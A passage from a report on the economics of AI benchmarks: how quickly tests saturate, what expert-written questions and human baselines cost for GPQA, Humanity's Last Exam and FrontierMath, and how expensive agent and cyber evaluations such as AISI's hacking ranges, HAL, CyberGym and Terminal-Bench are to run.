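The index also doesn't separate saturated tests from stagnated ones, where the top models have similarly low scores, so some of the 29 may be tests that no model can do yet.

Age mattered less than the four score histories suggest. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend wasn't statistically significant. But in a statistical model that included all the factors, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. Tests with more questions were less saturated, possibly in part because more questions make small gaps between models easier to detect.

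Tests with unpublished questions saturated no more slowly than public ones, but the study included only four unpublished tests, far too few to support a conclusion. Tests compiled by experts did somewhat better than others of similar age. None of the study's six hypotheses concerned the type of organization that made the test, so it can't show whether university benchmarks saturate sooner than others.

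### METR's tasks and the British government's networks

METR measures the length of a task by how long skilled people take to complete it. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to task length. The model's time horizon is the length at which this chance is 50%. To locate that point, METR needs tasks that the model often fails.

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough for the best models. Claude Opus 4.6 passed over 80% of the tasks, and there were only a dozen or so that the best models couldn't do reliably. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 60 hours. METR had introduced the measure only about a year earlier.

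This is a practical problem for developers that use such tests to show that a model is not yet dangerous. One of Anthropic's danger thresholds is whether a model could replace a junior researcher at the company, and Opus 4.6 also reached the top of Anthropic's own tests for this. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers, who said the model could not. A survey of a developer's own staff is much weaker evidence than a test that the model fails.

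The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has had the same problem with hacking tests. It builds simulated company networks and measures how far a model can break into them. One of these, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average. The network still separated models well at that point, but AISI warned that undefended networks would soon be too easy for this purpose.

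In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, another AISI network, which simulates an industrial control system. A later version of the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also doubled the earlier version's success rate on The Last Ones.

AISI then spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to design, build and secure a harder network, Zero Energy. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberately planted way in, as AISI explains in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The head of AISI said the institute had expected the network to go unsolved for much longer. AISI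 had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the network may be somewhat harder than these results suggest.

On Zero Energy, OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The test couldn't rank the two newer models by success rate, but it could still distinguish them by speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

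In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models soon beat that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A network like Zero Energy takes five months to build. At the estimated rate, its builders would have to aim for tasks slightly more than twice as long as current models can reliably complete for the test to be at the limit of models' ability when it is finished.

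### Whether speed favours permanent staff

Slow publication looks like a serious handicap for universities. The main AI conferences usually take five to six months to publish a paper. That is about a tenth of the time between MMLU's release and scores above 90%, but more than a quarter of the 19 months it took a model to reach 87% on FrontierMath. It is also about half of the year or so in which METR's tasks worked well, and longer than Zero Energy lasted.

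But few benchmark makers wait for publication. Humanity's Last Exam is the clearest example. *Nature* received the article on 7 May 2025 and put it online almost nine months later, on 28 January 2026. By then GPT-5 had tripled the best score from the test's launch. The delay did the test little harm, because its makers had posted the paper and questions a year before publication and developers were already using them. University groups can also post their work early, and both MMLU and GPQA circulated before a conference published them. So slow publishing is a poor explanation for the fall in universities' share of Western benchmark authors.

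The work of building and maintaining a test may better explain the move. When a model beat The Last Ones, AISI had people who could start on a harder network straight away. The Center for AI Safety has spent a year revising HLE-Rolling, and Epoch AI rechecked all of FrontierMath. A professor would have to fit this work around teaching and other research, and the doctoral students who built the first version may have graduated. Academics would probably also get less credit for a corrected second version than for a new paper.

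This is a reason to have permanent staff, but a university can employ them too. Stanford's HELM project, for example, took the kind of organised, repetitive work that people associate with a company. If only speed mattered, a university centre with a few engineers should keep up with a nonprofit of the same size. The harder question is who pays the engineers, which is about cost rather than speed.

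Some useful tests take little time to build. At a staff gathering, Epoch AI's researchers bought a piece of IKEA furniture, laid out and labelled the parts, gave models the instruction manual, and asked them in which step each part first appears. The best models scored about 40%, although the researchers' informal trials suggested people could do the task in well under half an hour. Epoch AI thinks one person could still make an interesting test of this kind in a week. A student could do that as easily as an institute, so the need for speed gives permanent staff an advantage mainly on tests that take months to build.

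Expensive tests saturated too. FrontierMath had funding from OpenAI and problems from expert mathematicians, and a government institute and a security firm backed Zero Energy. A large budget therefore doesn't guarantee that a test will stay useful for long, although cheaper tests from the same period might have saturated even sooner. A well-funded maker can at least build another test when models beat the last one, which a university group often can't do if its grant covers only one benchmark.

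The best models still mostly fail some tests. In November 2026, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of specialist work such as chip design and quantitative trading, on which the best model scored 12%. The same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), from Epoch AI, tested six models on tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. But scores that start low can rise quickly. The best model at the launch of Humanity's Last Exam scored only 8.5%, and the top score passed 50% within a year and a half.

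## How hard questions are written and what they cost

Once models could pass existing exams, anyone who wanted a harder test had to get experts to write new questions. If cost explains why benchmark-making moved out of universities, those questions should have become more expensive as models improved.

GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath got experts' time in different ways. A university group paid people to write and check GPQA's questions. For Humanity's Last Exam, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI offered contributors prizes and co-authorship. Epoch AI hired mathematicians for FrontierMath with money from OpenAI.

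### GPQA

Researchers at New York University made GPQA in 2023. They wanted "Google-proof" questions, which an expert could answer but a capable outsider couldn't, even with a search engine. One of the questions, reproduced in the blog post *What the hell Is GPQA, anyway?*, is how many isomers (molecules with the same atoms arranged differently) are in the final product of a series of chemical reactions.

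Six people worked on each question. An expert in biology, physics or chemistry wrote it. A second expert in the same field tried to answer it and gave comments, which the writer could use to revise it. A third expert tried the revised version. Finally, three skilled people from other fields tried it with access to the web. The question probably had a single right answer if the experts reached the same answer as the writer, and that answer was probably hard to look up if the people from other fields failed.

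This cost about $120,000, according to *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?*, a blog post by one of GPQA's makers, whose own salary is not in the figure. The people who wrote and checked the questions earned almost $100 an hour on average. The post gives a simplified breakdown of half an hour to write a question, 15 minutes for each of the two experts who checked it, and 20 minutes for each of the three outsiders. That makes two hours, or nearly $200, per question. At that rate, the 546 questions collected would have cost about $109,000, close to the reported figure.

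Dividing the full $120,000 by 546 gives about $220 per question. To get into GPQA Diamond, a question needed right answers from both experts, or from one if the other had made a clear mistake. The 198 Diamond questions cost about $606 each, because the researchers also had to pay for the questions they left out.

Writing took a quarter of the time in this breakdown, and the outsiders' attempts to answer the questions took half. The outsiders also received large bonuses for right answers. Without bonuses, they could have guessed quickly and moved on, and easy questions would have looked Google-proof. The bonuses seem to have worked, because the outsiders spent an average of more than 35 minutes on each question.

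With more money, the researchers could have checked the questions more thoroughly. The last expert to review one question about quantum physics pointed out a mistake in the wording, but it stayed because the researchers did only one round of revision. The author thinks such a test could cost high six or even seven figures if experts spent much longer on each question.

Besides money, the researchers needed experts who cared about testing AI, because most people with deep expertise already have good jobs and aren't looking for extra income. The author thinks the main obstacles to good benchmarks are motivation and a lot of difficult logistical work.

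### Humanity's Last Exam

In autumn 2024, Humanity's Last Exam invited experts to submit questions through a website. Each submission needed an answer, a detailed solution, and the contributor's name and institution. One accepted ecology question asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

Before any person reviewed a question, the organisers' system tried it on leading models, four for questions with images and six for those with only text. If the question called for an exact answer, every model had to get it wrong. On a multiple-choice question, one model was allowed to be right, because it might have guessed. In *Writing Humanity's Last Exam*, a contributor describes how annoying it was that several models would often get a question wrong, but one would get it right and disqualify the question.

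The system logged more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed to answer about 13,000 of them. Reviewers with graduate degrees graded these submissions and helped the contributors improve them, with one to three reviews per question, which left about 6,000 candidates. The organisers made the final choice together with reviewers they had trained, and kept some questions private. Scale AI announced a public set of 3,000, which the organisers later cut to 2,500 while removing faulty questions and ones that a web search could answer. That is about 28 attempts for every question now public, although some attempts were probably revisions of the same question.

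Using models as the first filter saved a lot of money. On GPQA, paid outsiders did a similar job and took up half of the experts' time. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam also saved on checking. Two experts had tried to solve each GPQA question, but according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam didn't have to verify each solution in full. The organisers had students from leading American universities solve two samples of 200 questions before the release, and afterwards offered rewards for finding serious errors.

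Humanity's Last Exam offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. That averages $200 for each of the 2,500 public questions, slightly less than GPQA's $220. But at most 550 questions could win a prize, so at least 1,950 of the public questions, or 78%, won nothing.

Those writers did become co-authors, because *Humanity's Last Exam* offered a place on the author list to anyone with an accepted question. Co-authorship has some value for an academic, especially as the article later appeared in *Nature*, and offering it cost the organisers almost nothing. Even after the first release, so many researchers wanted to contribute that the organisers reopened submissions and received thousands more.

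A rough calculation shows how much this labour was worth. Suppose that each of the 13,000 submissions that stumped the models took half an hour to write and 15 minutes to review, as in the GPQA breakdown. At $100 an hour, the writing would have cost $650,000 and the reviewing $325,000, for a total of almost twice the prize money. Another 57,000 attempts failed to stump the models. If each took just ten minutes, that adds 9,500 hours, worth $950,000 at the same rate.

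These are guesses, and the true figures could be much higher, since a question that every leading model gets wrong probably takes more than half an hour to write. Still, the cash spent on Humanity's Last Exam, like that spent on MMLU, is clearly a poor guide to what the same questions would cost to buy.

### FrontierMath

The technology investor Nat Friedman paid for the FrontierMath pilot. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to pay for the full version, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, which it owns, and later paid for an expansion with harder problems.

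Epoch AI sorts FrontierMath problems into four tiers, described in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The first three range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. Tier 4 originally had 50 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. A typical problem would take a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest would take days.

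Epoch AI's job advertisement *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)* is the best guide to what FrontierMath's question writers earned. It doesn't mention FrontierMath, but the description fits. Epoch AI wanted up to three people with a doctorate in mathematics or equivalent knowledge to write difficult original problems whose answers appeared nowhere online, and to review each other's problems before these went into the benchmark. It offered full-time writers $2,000 a month plus $300 to $1,000 per question, depending on difficulty, and expected total pay to average about $10,000 a month.

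About $8,000 of that would come from per-question payments, which means eight questions a month at the top rate or about 27 at the bottom rate. Each question would therefore cost $375 to $1,250 in writers' pay, and 300 questions would cost roughly $110,000 to $375,000.

If a full-time month is 160 hours, writers would have had 6 to 20 hours per question, including time spent reviewing, and would have earned a little over $60 an hour, less than the GPQA average. So if the advertisement is representative, FrontierMath questions cost more because they took longer, not because mathematicians charged more per hour.

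FrontierMath's problems also have to suit automatic marking. A model submits a short Python program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. Epoch AI's software runs the program and marks the answer right or wrong. This makes marking very cheap but writing the problems harder. Much of research mathematics consists of proofs, which software can't simply compare with a reference answer, so the writer has to find a problem with one definite answer. That answer also has to be hard to guess, or a model could get credit without doing the mathematics.

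For Tier 4, Epoch AI offered mathematicians $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini model couldn't solve, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. In May 2025, Epoch AI brought 30 mathematicians to Berkeley for a weekend to finish the set. It paid towards their travel and expected each to arrive with a problem based on their own research.

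At the meeting they split into groups of six and tried problems on the model. Ken Ono, a mathematician at the University of Virginia and a consultant for Epoch AI, gave it what he considered a good doctoral-level problem, one that experts would recognise as an open question in number theory. The model solved it in about ten minutes. By the end of the weekend, the group had found ten problems that the model couldn't solve.

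Thirty people working for two days put in 60 days of work, or six for each of the ten successful problems, not counting preparation. If all ten problems earned the full reward, the rewards totaled $75,000. The mathematicians apparently got no reward for problems the model solved. As models improve, more of the experts' work goes into questions that turn out to be too easy.

An estimate posted on an online forum puts the total cost of FrontierMath between $400,000 and $2 million. This is probably too high, because it is based on 1,000 problems, and OpenAI commissioned only 300. The 1,000 figure seems to come from Epoch AI's job advertisement *Senior Mathematician, AI Benchmarking*, which was for leading a separate project with easier problems, some of them at the level of high-school competitions.

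For 300 problems, the forum's low, middle and high estimates are about $190,000, $400,000 and $1.1 million. The highest assumes 60 full-time writers working for three months, but Epoch AI had advertised for up to three writers. The original 300 problems seem most likely to have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Tier 4 and later error correction would add to that.

### Comparing the cost per question

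| Test | What the money covers | Total | Questions | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, all questions | Writing and checking | about $120,000 | 546 | $220 |
| GPQA Diamond | Writing and checking, including questions left out | about $120,000 | 198 | $606 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Prizes only | $500,000 | 2,500 | $200 |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | Writers' pay, worked out from the advertisement | $110,000–$375,000 | 300 | $375–$1,250 |
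| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | Rewards only, if every problem earned one | $375,000 | 50 | $7,500 |

Hard questions seem to have become more expensive. A FrontierMath Tier 4 problem in 2025 cost about 34 times as much as a GPQA question in 2023, partly because FrontierMath was much harder for the models of its day. Epoch AI could have paid less for easier problems, but the test would have stopped being useful sooner.

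Pay per hour seems to have changed much less. Mercor, a data company, has advertised part-time work writing and reviewing mathematics tasks for testing models at $72 to $80 an hour. These tasks, which involve diagrams and geometric figures, may need less expertise than GPQA did, but there is little sign here that experts have become many times more expensive. The number of hours a usable question takes has changed more.

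The table also leaves out the pay of the people who ran the projects. Epoch AI offered $200,000 a year to the leader of its 1,000-problem project and expected the job to last seven months. That comes to about $117,000, nearly as much as the $120,000 that GPQA's writers and checkers earned altogether. GPQA also needed someone to do this work, but the $120,000 doesn't include that person's salary. A nonprofit that hires a project leader for one benchmark pays the full cost of organising it, while a university may already be paying the researcher who does the same job.

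Epoch AI has since tried to avoid one expense by using unsolved problems. The writer doesn't need to know the answer, because a program built for each problem can check whether a proposed solution works. But mathematicians still have to find suitable problems and help build the programs, and Epoch AI says paying them is the main cost.

### The cost of human baselines

A human baseline can cost more than the questions. GPQA got its baseline from the checking process, in which two experts and three outsiders tried each question. At an hour per question, the outsiders' work would have cost nearly $55,000 by the simplified breakdown.

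Epoch AI had to arrange a separate test of how people do on FrontierMath. Its *FrontierMath competition* invited people to spend four and a half hours on the problems for a guaranteed $150 each, about $33 an hour, plus a share of $10,000 in prizes. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave $70,000 in March 2025 towards this and some further testing of the benchmark, according to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements*. The competition covered only some of the problems, and people had only hours for problems that can take days.

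The problem is worse for METR's long tasks. A METR researcher calculated in 2026 what it would take to add 50 tasks of 32 hours each. With two people attempting each task, this would require

50 × 32 × 2 = 3,200 hours

of specialists' time. The researcher thought that it would easily cost upwards of $1 million, before counting the work of designing the tasks. That is at least $20,000 per task, about 90 times what a whole GPQA question cost.

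The million-dollar figure implies pay of more than $310 an hour. At GPQA's rate of about $100 an hour, the total would be $320,000. The higher figure could still be right, because some people will give up or fail, and specialists who can spare most of a working week are probably hard to find. But the number of hours is more certain than the hourly rate.

For a fixed number of tasks, the hours needed for human baselines grow in proportion to the length of each task. If a test's tasks had to double in length every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated for hacking tasks, its baselines would take almost six times as many hours after a year. No plausible change in specialists' pay would affect the cost as much.

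### A model of rising costs

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that this is a general problem, that useful benchmark questions depend on a small group of elite experts, and that replacing old questions costs more and more as models improve. Mark Esposito, the lead author, is chief economist at micro1, a company that recruits professionals and sells their labour to AI developers for training and testing models. The company published the paper on its own website. The argument may still be right, but micro1 would benefit if people accepted that expert labour is scarce and worth paying more for.

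They start by writing a model's benchmark score, s, as

s = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is the model's true quality, ξ is any consistent bias (for instance, because the model trained on the questions), and ε is random error. B is the benchmark's validity, meaning how well its questions separate the leading models. When B falls, the random error counts for more and the score becomes less informative.

B is a weighted sum over all the questions. Before weighting, each question contributes

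φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z is how far the question has leaked or developers have trained towards it. The function φ is largest when θ equals c and falls away on both sides. A problem about choosing marbles no longer helps to compare leading models, because they all solve it. A problem that no model can solve doesn't help either. Only questions near the limit of what models can do are useful, and that limit keeps moving.

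Writing a question of difficulty θ costs C(θ), which Esposito and Zhang assume rises faster and faster as θ increases. If, for illustration, the cost is $100 × θ², moving from difficulty 1 to 2 raises it by $300, from $100 to $400. Moving from 9 to 10 raises it by $1,900, from $8,100 to $10,000. Because useful questions must have a difficulty close to c, replacing each one costs about C(c), which rises faster and faster as models improve.

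This conclusion follows directly from the assumption about C, so the model is not evidence that costs really behave this way. The conclusion also depends on how one measures ability, which has no natural unit. For example, the cost of METR's baselines rises linearly if ability means the length of task that an AI model can complete, but exponentially if it means the number of times that length has doubled. A claim about cost over time would be easier to test.

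The evidence comes from micro1's records of more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned 15% to 25% more per hour on the platform than in their main jobs. This premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. That gap is small next to the differences in the cost of benchmark questions. It also compares hourly pay between tasks, so it doesn't show how pay changed over the years or what a benchmark question costs.

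Questions can also be hard for models without being hard for people. Epoch AI's furniture test, for example, needed no elite experts, and models still did badly on it. Esposito and Zhang's model doesn't account for such a test, because in it, harder questions come from better experts. Their argument is more convincing for academic subjects such as mathematics, where models have already caught up with most of the people who could write the questions.

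In the model, a good benchmark helps everyone who relies on its scores, but its maker receives only a fraction, α, of that value, so private makers spend too little on benchmarks. If α is 0.1, for example, a maker will stop spending when another dollar brings back only a dollar, even though that dollar would still produce $10 of value for everyone together.

Esposito and Zhang apply this to private makers in general, but α could differ a lot between organisations. A university group mainly earns citations, which don't pay for more questions. A data company can use a famous test to attract customers, and a developer can use one to find out where its model fails. If costs are rising, the makers who get the most back from tests should be the last to stop making them. A philanthropic funder may also pay for a test solely for its public benefit. Rising costs could therefore shift the work towards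 companies and nonprofits even if no university had become poorer.

### Who wrote the questions and who organised the work

These figures give the cost explanation some support. Humanity's Last Exam offered about four times as much in prizes as GPQA cost to write and check, and the most expensive questions here came from a nonprofit with funding from an AI developer.

But a university with a good grant could afford these sums, and GPQA came from one. Epoch AI did not have the money for FrontierMath when it planned the benchmark and had to look for a funder. A mathematics department could have done the same, although a university might have been less willing to let OpenAI own the questions.

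Universities still had experts who could write hard questions. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam came from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries, and Scale AI says that most were active researchers or professors. The author list supports this, with many people from universities such as Stanford, Berkeley and Cambridge, though it also includes many independent researchers and some employees of companies such as Google and Microsoft. Academics very likely wrote most of the questions, but the list doesn't show how many each person wrote.

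Academics also wrote questions for FrontierMath. Epoch AI named Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, among those who had written questions for its benchmarks. It also hoped the leader of its 1,000-problem project would have a network of academics to recruit as writers.

Even the checking of Humanity's Last Exam relied on universities. The *Nature* article lists 74 people under Scale AI, but about 60 of them appear in the earlier paper as auditors, and the organisers say they recruited university students for that job. Counting people by their affiliation in *Nature* would therefore probably make Scale AI's team look much larger than it was. The organisers' accounts may also understate the exam's cost, because if professors wrote questions during working hours, their universities paid for that time.

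Nonprofits and companies mainly took over the organising and funding of hard benchmarks. Experts at universities still wrote many of the questions, but a nonprofit or company now chose the rules, recruited the writers, ran the checks and published the result. People like Dan Hendrycks also took their skill in designing benchmarks with them when they left universities, though expertise in subjects such as number theory or hummingbird anatomy mostly stayed there.

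This fits the view of GPQA's maker that logistics are the main obstacle. A data company like Scale AI recruits experts and checks their work every day, so a benchmark is a fairly small addition to its normal business. A research group would have to build a website, attract contributors and find reviewers for thousands of submissions, and then might never use any of it again. A university group repeating Humanity's Last Exam could probably find willing experts through its own contacts, but it would have more trouble finding half a million dollars for prizes and enough staff to handle 13,000 submissions.

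## What university groups can still afford

A benchmark costs money both to write and to run on every new model, and a single run of an agent benchmark can cost thousands of dollars. University groups can still make tests that developers use, especially from existing material, but few can afford to run the expensive ones regularly.

### Why agents cost more to test

A question in MMLU needs only one short answer. In an agent benchmark, the model gets a task, such as fixing a fault in a program, and uses a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model opens a file or runs a command, then chooses its next step based on the result. It sometimes repeats this a hundred times or more.

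Developers charge by the token (a word or part of a word) for what a model reads as well as for what it writes. At each step, the model usually has to read the record of everything it has done so far. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to this record, a task with n steps makes the model read

1,000 × n(n + 1)/2

tokens in total. That is 55,000 tokens for 10 steps but about 5 million for 100. At $15 per million tokens, the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025, reading would cost 83 cents for the shorter task and $76 for the longer one. Real bills are usually lower, because developers give discounts on text that a model has already read and many scaffolds trim the record. Still, the cost can rise much faster than the number of steps.

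Each task also needs its own computer, usually virtual, with the right files and programs. Keeping hundreds of these working is hard even for a large company. Epoch AI points out that infrastructure problems limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The best public accounts come from a project led from Princeton, described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). Setting up one agent benchmark used to take up to a week of one person's work, and running it one task at a time could take weeks. The team wrote software that runs hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cut the running time to hours.

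They then tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs, each a single attempt at one task, cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Stanford's HELM project had spent about the same on access fees three years earlier, but it covered far more models and tests.

Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and two Princeton programmes funded the Princeton leaderboard, HAL, and OpenAI gave the team free use of its models. The team still skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, because they expected it to cost about $20,000. They also had to discard results they had already paid for from one customer-service scaffold, after finding that its worked examples included tasks from the customer-service test.

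For most tests, each combination of model and scaffold got only one attempt per task, which is a problem because agents are inconsistent. On the customer-service test τ-bench, for example, performance can fall from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when an agent has to succeed eight times out of eight, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). If the agent had a 60% chance on every task, it would succeed all eight times on only 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, of them. So it must do some tasks reliably and others only occasionally, and a single attempt can't show which.

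Hugging Face calculated that repeating the whole of HAL eight times would cost about $320,000, but nobody has run the experiment. By April 2026, HAL had paused testing new models to work on reliability. Its data had grown to 29,923 attempts by October, but many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark were still missing because of the expense, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026).

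Spending more doesn't always improve the score, either. On Online Mind2Web, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and got 40% of tasks right, while another cost $171 and got 42%. A group with little money can therefore get good value if it knows which scaffold to use, but it has to try several to find out.

### Shortening a test

Researchers can often cut most of the questions from a benchmark. One study that Hugging Face describes cut the computing needed to run HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. Another replaced MMLU's 14,000 questions with 100 and still estimated scores to within about 2%.

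Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, tried to do this for agent benchmarks by keeping only the tasks that earlier agents had passed between 30% and 70% of the time. An attempt tells you most about an agent when the result is hard to predict. If p is the chance of success, the information it gives is proportional to

p(1 − p)

which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.09 when p is 0.1. This rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, so the tests became roughly 2 to 3 times shorter. Hugging Face puts the saving at 2 to 3.5 times.

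The saving is so much smaller partly because agent benchmarks have few tasks to begin with. HAL's version of SWE-bench Verified has 50, so cutting it by a factor of 140, as with MMLU, would leave less than one.

Scores also depend on the scaffold. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. In Ndzomga's study, the best shortened tests still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order when the scaffold was new, but they explained only 65% of the variation in scores instead of 90%. A short test may therefore be enough to choose between two agents, but it's a poor way to check whether a model has passed a fixed danger threshold.

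The limit of 3.5 may also be too pessimistic. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, found that three representative tasks from each of 52 benchmarks nearly reproduced that benchmark's full ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.92. But the 16 combinations of model and scaffold they ranked ranged from small, cheap models to the best available, so they were fairly easy to tell apart. They also had full results to use when picking the three tasks. A group testing two similar new models would have neither advantage.

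### When the task is research

Costs rise again when agents have to do research. In OpenAI's PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Hugging Face estimates that one evaluation costs about $9,500. Model access for the agent costs about $400 per paper, or $8,000 in total. A second model grades the work against 8,316 criteria, which costs another $1,320, and each paper needs 12 hours on a graphics processor.

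Comparing six models with three runs each would cost more than $150,000. Because many groups couldn't afford the full test, OpenAI also released a version that grades the code without running it. That version costs about $4,200, but it can't show whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

University groups can test models more cheaply if they wait. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. But running the newest models gets 3 to 18 times more expensive each year because they use so much more computing. A university can cheaply test what the best models could do a year ago, but that is little help to anyone who wants to know about a model released last week. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier,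 2025) suggests that thorough and timely testing might cost millions of dollars a year.

### Tests made from existing material

University groups have kept the cost of questions down as MMLU's makers did, by using what other people had already written. Researchers at Princeton built SWE-bench in 2023 from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults, known as issues. The model gets a real issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that resolves it. The project's own tests then check the change. Programmers had already described each fault, fixed it and written the tests, so the researchers mostly had to collect and filter these examples.

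People still use SWE-bench, but mainly in later versions such as SWE-bench Verified. Some newer tests with SWE-bench in their names remain hard. The best model solves 39.3% of Senior SWE-bench and 16.6% of SWE-bench CLI, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page.

LiveCodeBench, from researchers at Berkeley, MIT and Cornell, takes problems from new programming contests, which helps against contamination. It is cheap to run because a computer can check the programs that models write. But Shi and colleagues report that by 2026 the best models were close to the maximum score. Adding problems from newer contests can't do much about this, because organisers write them for human contestants, so they won't get much harder from month to month.

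Stanford researchers also drew on contests for Cybench, whose 40 tasks come from "capture the flag" competitions, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. These practice systems are tidier than real software, and later security tests have increasingly used flaws in real programs.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these later tests, uses 1,507 flaws in 188 software projects. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs random input to make them crash. The agent gets a description of a flaw and the code from before the repair, and has to produce an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one. A computer can check both results.

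Six Berkeley researchers made CyberGym, including Dawn Song, who had also worked on MMLU. Most of the software flaws came from an existing collection. An AI model filtered out programmers' notes that were too vague and turned the rest into task descriptions. When the researchers checked 300 of the results by hand, 96% were good enough.

CyberGym also avoided the cost of a human baseline. Security experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw, so paying them to attempt every task once would cost about $750,000 at GPQA's rate of $100 an hour. CyberGym didn't need people to show that its tasks were possible, because OSS-Fuzz had already found an input that triggers each flaw.

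Running the test cost more. The researchers used over $40,000 of model access, about as much as all of HAL, and the US National Science Foundation paid for part of the work. Testing one model on every task cost about $3,000 even without extended reasoning, so they also offer a random selection of 300 tasks, which should cost about $600 to run. The best result they report is 22.0%, from GPT-5 with extended reasoning on that selection.

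Developers have since reported CyberGym results in the system cards for Claude and for the Chinese model families Kimi and GLM. A follow-up, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, June 2026), contains 920 flaws that an agent has to find, demonstrate and repair. Four of CyberGym's six authors worked on it, and the team automated much of the work of turning public records into tasks.

### Terminal-Bench

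Terminal-Bench tests how well an agent works through a text command line. Stanford and the Laude Institute, a nonprofit that supports computer-science research, led the first version, released in May 2025. People wrote its 80 tasks by hand instead of taking them from existing records, and Terminal-Bench credits several to outside contributors. In one task, the agent has to build Linux, the core of an operating system, from its source code.

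Merrill and Shaw (2025), who made the test, report in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* that by November the project had 100 contributors and virtually every leading developer had used the test. So a university could still help start a test that became widely used in the industry, even when people had to write the tasks from scratch. But it needed a lot of help, some of it from companies.

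Maintaining it has been a lot of work. For example, the makers had to replace a task about downloading a YouTube video because YouTube kept changing its defences against automated visitors. When version 3.0 came out in July 2026, the best model solved 34.4% of it. Version 4.0 followed a month later with 66 tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has since solved 64.8% of it. Part of that rise comes from changes to the test, such as giving agents more time and fixing faulty tasks. With those changes, Claude Fable 5's score rose from 33.8% on version 3.0 to 44.5% on version 4.0.

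Snorkel AI, a data company that sponsors the project, lists the cost of running 22 of the models on version 4.0. The runs cost from about $100 to $9,600 each and about $80,000 in total, twice the cost of HAL. Terminal-Bench acknowledges grants for the leaderboard from OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai, SpaceX AI and the Laude Institute. All of these funders except the Laude Institute have models on the leaderboard.

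Prices on the same list can fall quickly. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, solved 58.2% of the tasks for $3,300. GPT-6.1 Sol, released 26 days later, matched that score for $600.

Terminal-Bench has also become less of a university project. The announcement of version 3.0 names the Laude Institute and Harbor, the project's software platform, as hosts, and its sponsors include Google, Scale AI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mike Merrill, who announced version 2.0 with Alex Shaw, now works at Anthropic, according to the affiliations listed in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*.

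### FrontierMath Erdős

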